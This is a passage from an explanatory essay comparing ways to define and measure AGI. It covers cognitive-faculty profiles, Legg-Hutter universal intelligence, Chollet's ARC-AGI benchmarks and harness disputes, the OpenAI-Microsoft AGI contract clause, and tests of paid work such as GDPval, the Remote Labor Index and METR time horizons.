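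His second objection is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues test a system once, but a model might score 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow in a fresh session. Reynolds therefore wants to retest systems under changed conditions and also report whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same, whether the system remembers what someone taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can correct itself. A better formula can't supply these results, because they require repeated testing.

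### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's first proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), avoided a single score. It reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should be based on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance, and it should require mental but not physical tasks. It should count abilities that a system has even if nobody has yet put them to use. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, and it should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

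The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. The examples are from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
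| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple programs at the competent level but performed most other tasks at the emerging level, so Morris and colleagues placed them at level 1. Different definitions of AGI correspond to different levels of the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI was already here fits level 1, most traditional definitions fit level 2, and OpenAI's economic definition comes closest to level 4.

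To reach a level, a system has to perform well enough on most mental tasks. This rule is more lenient than the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system could fail every memory test and still do well on most tasks. Morris and colleagues guard against one such gap by making the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. They don't specify how much learning is enough, or whether it has to last beyond a single session.

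In March 2026 Google DeepMind moved closer to the stricter view. The framework of Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, has ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

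The last two combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues drew the list from experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as mental tests, and it differs considerably from the CHC list. It has no separate faculty for mathematics or reading. They left out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it for every faculty.

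For each faculty, testers would use several kinds of task, some easy for people and some very hard. They would keep the tasks private, and an independent body would check both the tasks and the results. The resulting profile would give the system's percentile among the sampled adults for each faculty. It would have no total score, which avoids having to choose how to average the faculties, although someone would still have to combine the tasks within each faculty into one score.

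Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so the real share is larger, but it must be less than half. A person with this profile is unusually well-rounded rather than average. Burnell and colleagues avoid setting a pass mark, and anyone who adds one will have to decide whether to require a balance of abilities that most people lack.

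The framework so far contains profiles of three invented systems and no results for real ones. Many of the necessary tests didn't exist when it appeared. To get them, Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers scheduled the results for 1 June. The competition can supply tasks, but comparing AI systems with people also requires a large representative sample of adults to take the same tests.

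### Whether human categories fit machines

The most serious objection to this approach is that its categories come from factor analysis, which detects only abilities in which people differ. If everyone in a sample remembered yesterday equally well, they would all get the same score on a test of that ability. The test would then correlate with nothing, and the theory would omit the ability. Similarly, a strong correlation with the general factor shows that an ability helps to predict other abilities among people, nearly all of whom can form memories of new events. It can't show what happens to a mind that lacks this ability. Human data are therefore least informative about the gaps that matter most in machines, where a machine lacks an ability that nearly all people have.

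Mitchell's warning about human exams also applies to intelligence tests. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known example, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. It measures reasoning in people because nearly all of them can see the shapes easily. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they were given written descriptions of the same puzzles instead of pictures, and then did better than most people. Their low scores on the pictures were probably due to poor vision. A machine with poor vision can lose points for visual processing, reasoning, working memory and speed at once, so low scores in all four may largely reflect that one weakness.

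*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that decades of validation on people can't show that an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using CHC theory as a list of things to test from treating the scores as measures of a machine's abilities, which requires evidence about machines. Researchers would also need such evidence to determine whether AI scores form factors of their own.

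Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list has to start from them. They add that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a system to hide a weakness behind a strength, and they acknowledge that the abilities overlap and that their weights are only one reasonable choice. These answers support the list of abilities better than the total score. Even without factor analysis, it is clear that an assistant that forgets every conversation can't do some things that most adults can. But the claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI depends on the categories, the weights and the use of a mean all being right.

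Burnell and colleagues go further, conceding that some human faculties probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have faculties people lack. Language models, for instance, take in text without seeing or hearing it. People have no equivalent ability, so Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They call the framework a starting point and accept that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects work in the real world.

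Burnell and colleagues also try to avoid imposing human categories on AI by ignoring how a system does something. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because human brains appear to have both, but Burnell and colleagues measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Suppose a system has a built-in notes file that it writes to every evening and searches the next morning. If it remembers as well as a person does, they would credit it with memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a contortion, because they don't regard searching a database as a substitute for memory.

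## The case for defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new things

Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. judge a system by what it can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it without making a system better at learning new things. Engineers can write knowledge of a game into a program, as they did with Deep Blue, or have the program practise on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Either program may beat every human player and still be useless at a different game. Chollet considers a system intelligent to the extent that it can master something new with little experience.

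### Universal intelligence

A mathematical measure of general ability already existed when Chollet took up the question. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, worked it out with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

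- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which can be anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, as long as a computer could simulate it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
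- Σ adds up the results for all such environments.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so ten more bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has to find out from what happens. Wasted moves can reduce its reward, so quick learners tend to score higher. Deep Blue would score almost nothing, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing in any other environment.

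Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification because a shorter program doesn't obviously make an environment matter more.

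The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose only two environments exist, each with two buttons. In the steady environment, the same button gives a reward every time, while in the alternating one, the buttons take turns. One agent, Stay, usually presses the button that gave the last reward, and another, Switch, usually presses the other one. On machine A, the steady environment takes one bit to describe and the alternating one takes three, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On machine B, the lengths are reversed.

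| Agent | Reward, steady | Reward, alternating | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.2 |
| Switch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

Neither agent changes, but Stay is more than twice as intelligent as Switch on machine A and less than half as intelligent as Switch on machine B.

The usual defence is that any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the two lengths for the same environment can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is relatively small when the programs are very long. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a translation program of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

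Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. On that machine, the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from the agent's usual behavior ends all future reward. They used a similar method to make AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, score almost as low as possible, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. These machines are deliberately contrived, and a sensible person would not choose one, but nobody has found an agreed mathematical test of which machines are sensible.

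Anyone who wants to use the measure has to choose a reference machine. The exact score also can't be calculated, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore estimated it by testing agents on randomly sampled programs, using one small programming language as the reference machine.

Even with a good reference machine, the formula doesn't account for where an agent's abilities came from. A designer could raise an agent's score without improving its ability to learn by giving it ready-made strategies for thousands of simple environments.

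### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet's measure counts what the designer supplied against the system. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, he averages the following quantity over the tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, whether from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is what it learns from practice or data. If one learner driver passes her test after 20 hours of lessons and another passes after 200, they have about the same skill, but the first has used much less experience. If the first has also driven a tractor since she was ten, she started with greater priors, so the difference in hours is weaker evidence that she learns more efficiently.

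Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has prepared for. It is close to zero for a learner driver who has practised the exact test route, and high for one who learned in a quiet village and must then drive through a city in the snow.

Chollet also defines these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula is as hard to calculate as Legg and Hutter's and depends on a reference machine in the same way. His practical proposal avoids much of the problem by giving up universality. He argues that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with people on tasks that need only the priors people have. These include the knowledge that hidden objects still exist and that some things move toward goals. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls this core knowledge.

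The definition excludes some of what people ordinarily call intelligence. An elderly judge may take weeks to learn a new filing system and still reason about a difficult case better than any student, because she has heard thousands of others. Chollet would call her ability skill, a product of earlier intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about his paper, doubts that all of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough to justify testing for efficient learning, but not to deny that a very skilled system that learns poorly is intelligent in some other sense.

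### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might contain several green outlines on black, and the second the same outlines with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

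The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmarks, describes five years in which most approaches did poorly on them. Two human testers scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The breakthrough came with systems that, after training, either adjust themselves to the examples in each puzzle or write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning, scored 75 per cent in December 2024 at a cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at more than $1,000. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75 per cent, at 49 cents per puzzle.

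ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people, who took about 300 seconds each, and each puzzle it kept was solved by at least two people. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the winner of its competition, which limits computing costs, had scored 24 per cent, and that the best system without that limit had scored 54 per cent. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90 per cent on both versions, according to the commentator Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

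| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20 | – |
| 2024 | Best open competition entry | 53.5 | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75 to 88 | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5 | – |
| 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Best system that repeatedly refines its answers | – | 54 |
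| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90 | over 90 |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper introducing the third version of the test, credits reasoning models with the first real signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Language models without the extra reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so more training text alone does not explain the rise in scores.

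But ARC Prize also believes that some of the later scores came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses those numbers, but the instructions hadn't mentioned them or the name of the benchmark. ARC Prize infers that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. The colour codes are good evidence that its training covered the format. But a model that has practised on similar puzzles still has to solve each new one, so the codes don't show how much of its score came from practice.

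In Chollet's formula, heavy practice increases a system's experience and lowers generalisation difficulty. Both changes should reduce the system's measured intelligence, but practice raises the percentage of puzzles it solves. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 therefore measured intelligence as Chollet defines it only while nobody trained much for them.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which ARC Prize keeps private. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has up to five keys and an undo button and can click on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules, so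 that practice on the public ones would help less.

To check that people could play the games, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only those that at least two of them completed. On this basis, it states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This is true of the visitors as a group, but any one visitor might fail several games, so Chen and colleagues' warning about comparing a machine with humanity applies.

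The scoring rewards using fewer actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI took, and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent for the level and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. An AI can get some credit for using fewer actions than people, but only up to 1.15 times their efficiency. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first.

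The score therefore differs from the share of games a system can solve. A system that completed every level in twice the human number of actions would score 25 per cent. One that completed the first three of five levels in the human number of actions and then got stuck would score 40 per cent (1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15).

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes in the game. The system can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score, and whatever it read during training isn't counted either. Chollet's formula would include that reading under priors or experience. ARC-AGI-3 instead measures how much a system needs to try out in a new game, and relies on the games being new enough to make earlier training irrelevant. Outsiders who don't know what a company trained its model on can't fully check that assumption.

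At launch the leading models scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, under an earlier scoring rule that used the second-best of the ten people as its baseline. The April revision of ARC Prize's paper reported a best score of 0.50 per cent.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
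| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official, earlier scoring | 0.37 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, revised scoring | 0.50 |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | 1.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

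In July, Alberto extrapolated from earlier scores and expected saturation by the end of the year. In September, Astra scored within a tenth of a point of full marks, though with a different harness from the one used for those earlier scores.

### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC Prize at first refused to use harnesses for its official scores, because a clever one can contain much of the solution. A team at Duke University built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model scored zero on another game with or without the harness. When ARC Prize announced the first milestone prizes in its 2026 competition, it noted that one winning entry did best on the hidden games with all of its extra components turned off. Both cases fit Chollet's argument that a designer's knowledge of some games can look like a machine's ability to learn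 any game.

OpenAI then raised a different problem, which was that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move in the official test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarise older material to save space. OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times the official score of 7.8 per cent, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

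Chollet accepted much of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He admits that using different settings for different companies' models makes them harder to compare.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features its developer designed. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's results on the 55 games it uses for commercial models.

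| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the first at maximum effort. It therefore seems able to work out the games, and to have trouble mainly with reconstructing its own work from notes.

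TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, even though Sol's score came from a stricter harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness, which is still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

The higher score is the fairer one to compare with people's. The visitors in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to start each move from a page of notes. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness too. The Standard harness is a reasonable way to compare companies, but requiring it for general intelligence would hold AI to a condition that people never had to meet.

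Astra was also efficient. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could win. Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of invented algebra, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

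Measured by the number of actions taken, Astra learns more efficiently than a typical person who completes the level, but people are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its visitors about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The designers considered counting time, computation and risk as well, but chose to use the number of actions as a proxy for all of them.

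### When no such tasks remain

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It points out that the games are small and closed. They have fixed goals and rules that never change at random, unlike most situations outside a game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. New benchmarks only partly address this criticism, because each consists of another class of puzzle.

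Chollet offered a more general criterion in December 2024, when o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that people would know AGI was here when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A low score can therefore count against AGI, because a system that fails at something most people find easy lacks some part of human generality. The system may still fail at other easy tasks after scoring well on one test, so a high score doesn't establish AGI.

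Under this criterion, Chollet has to accept incomplete evidence, because no test can show that it is impossible to create a task that is easy for people but hard for AI. Confidence can only grow as inventive people look for such a task and fail, and it depends on how hard they look. A small team giving up after a weekend would be very little evidence. For ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, designers built 414 candidate games with their own software and paid hundreds of people to try them.

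He must also disregard achievements that are beyond ordinary people. By his definition, a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't qualify as AGI if it couldn't learn a simple game. A system that matched ordinary people at everything they find easy would qualify even if it never discovered anything, and Chen and colleagues would agree, since they don't require discoveries either.

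They would find another consequence of Chollet's criterion harder to accept. Their alien might reason brilliantly over the radio and still be unable to tell whether a person in a photograph is embarrassed. Most people find that easy, so by this criterion the alien would not have general intelligence. Chollet can accept this because he ties his measure to human tasks from the start, but the criterion then tests for human-like generality. It also needs a limit on which tasks count, or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would rule out every system without a body.

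"Easy" and "hard" also need cutoffs. ARC Prize counts a game as easy for people if two in ten complete it, but many teachers would call an exam with that pass rate hard. It is also unclear whether a task still counts as hard for AI if a machine can do it, but only at 20 times what a person would cost.

ARC Prize's plans will test how firmly it holds to the criterion that tasks should be easy for humans and hard for AI. In September 2026 it was considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. According to its earlier paper on ARC-AGI-3, machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. They may be, but few people can produce such innovation either, and a benchmark that most people fail could not meet the criterion. More ordinary invention would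 fit it better. Most children, for example, can make up a playable game from objects in a room and change the rules when it gets boring.

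## The case for judging AGI by economically valuable work

Many people in the AI industry prefer to judge a system by the work that people do for pay, rather than by games like ARC Prize's. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet argues that the key question is now whether AI can "hold down a job", not whether it can think. We can answer that without a theory of what a mind is, just as a client can refuse to pay for a badly drawn floor plan without deciding whether the draughtsman understood it. The economy also provides a long list of tasks with a price for each, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their own tasks and weights.

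Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed this standard in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He argued that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the jobs people are paid to do. Researchers could therefore measure progress by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably. In his lecture slides, Nilsson puts this "employment test" next to the Turing test. His sample jobs include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system without a body would fail much of the test.

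The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because a system has to do better than people, not just acceptable work, and has to do so with little supervision. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but current tests of progress towards this goal nearly always do.

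### The AGI clause

The definition soon had financial consequences. In 2019 OpenAI needed capital for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed, and the charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute between them.

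The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the 36-page contract's definition of AGI, which is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system".

A later agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an extra condition beyond outperforming people at most work. Neither Microsoft's October 2025 announcement nor OpenAI's April 2026 announcement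 mentions the figure, so the evidence for it is The Information's report.

The definition required only the "ability" to generate $100 billion in profits, so a system could meet it before earning the money. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so earning that much would have taken many years. Judging a system sooner would have required a profit forecast, and the two companies had good reason to forecast differently.

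Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or the test they would apply. It did set out what depended on their verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to offer software access to OpenAI's models.
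- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer depended on the panel. They would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. They amended the agreement two months later, and OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 27 April does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft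 rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel and any duty to announce AGI have been removed.

They are very probably right, since the exclusivity has ended and the payments now have a fixed end date. Only the rights to research methods remain unclear, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision, but the main change it describes, the loss of exclusive access, had already happened in April.

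According to The Decoder, the companies renegotiated and ended the clause because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, not because anyone had worked out what AGI was. Their leaders had also become impatient with the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the October 2025 agreement relied on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds less emphasis on AGI in the principles Altman published in April 2026 than in the company's charter. When Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI was "there", his opinion probably no longer affected what Microsoft would receive.

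Jensen Huang's claim in March 2026 that AGI existed shows how far a threshold can be lowered while still sounding economic. It rested on an AI agent creating one briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. The threshold in the reported contract was a hundred times higher and counted profits, whereas a company can briefly be worth a billion dollars without making any. Running one popular app is also a very small part of "most economically valuable work", and if thousands of agents each launch an app, one may succeed mainly by luck. Huang himself thought such agents could not build Nvidia, which employs people in hundreds of different jobs and has had to keep them useful for more than thirty years.

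### Tests of paid work

OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to measure ability at paid work directly, because new technologies can take decades to spread through an economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages, counting only occupations in which at least 60 per cent of the work is digital. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, decided which tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, many with spreadsheets, photographs or design files attached.

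For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes tell which work was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Since this figure counts ties as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent, so Claude was a little further from equality than the figure suggests.

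Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a model would save. An expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, H the time an expert needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, M was between four and five minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 0.39. The total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the expert, but the expert who used it finished only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which was good enough only one time in eight, the expert would have lost time.

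The formula treats all failures alike, although a single catastrophic one could cost more than the model saves in a year. When additional experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3 per cent were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

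*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a much worse result for AI in the same month, October 2025. The index comes from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, and Hendrycks is one of its senior researchers. The team mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, together with the client's brief and files, rather than asking anyone to write tasks that represented an occupation. The final 240 projects include video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. People had spent more than 6,000 hours on them, for over $140,000.

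Trained evaluators and subject experts compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. They accepted the best system's work on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged carefully. Because so few projects passed, even two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

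Both tests compare AI with professionals on computer work, so the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 per cent needs explaining. Tasks in the Remote Labor Index are longer, which accounts for some of it. The median task there takes a person 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours in the graded part of GDPval. If a project were like two GDPval tasks that both had to succeed, a success rate of 47.6 per cent would fall to about 23 per cent (0.476²), which is still nine times the actual 2.5 per cent.

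Differences in the kind of work probably account for most of the rest. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Language models were already fairly good at these. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, audio and video, where one noticeable flaw can make the whole product unusable. It also leaves out some work that suits AI, such as back-end development (writing the programs that run on a website's servers), because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. A company that mostly writes reports would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index.

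Both tests leave out much of a normal working day. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require talking to other people or knowing things that nobody has written down, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need contact with the client. GDPval also gives a model nearly everything it needs in one message. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, which employers expect even new employees to do.

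METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can manage. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people do them to establish how long each takes, and programs then score most of the models' attempts. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, k describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. The horizon expresses task difficulty in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person ten hours.

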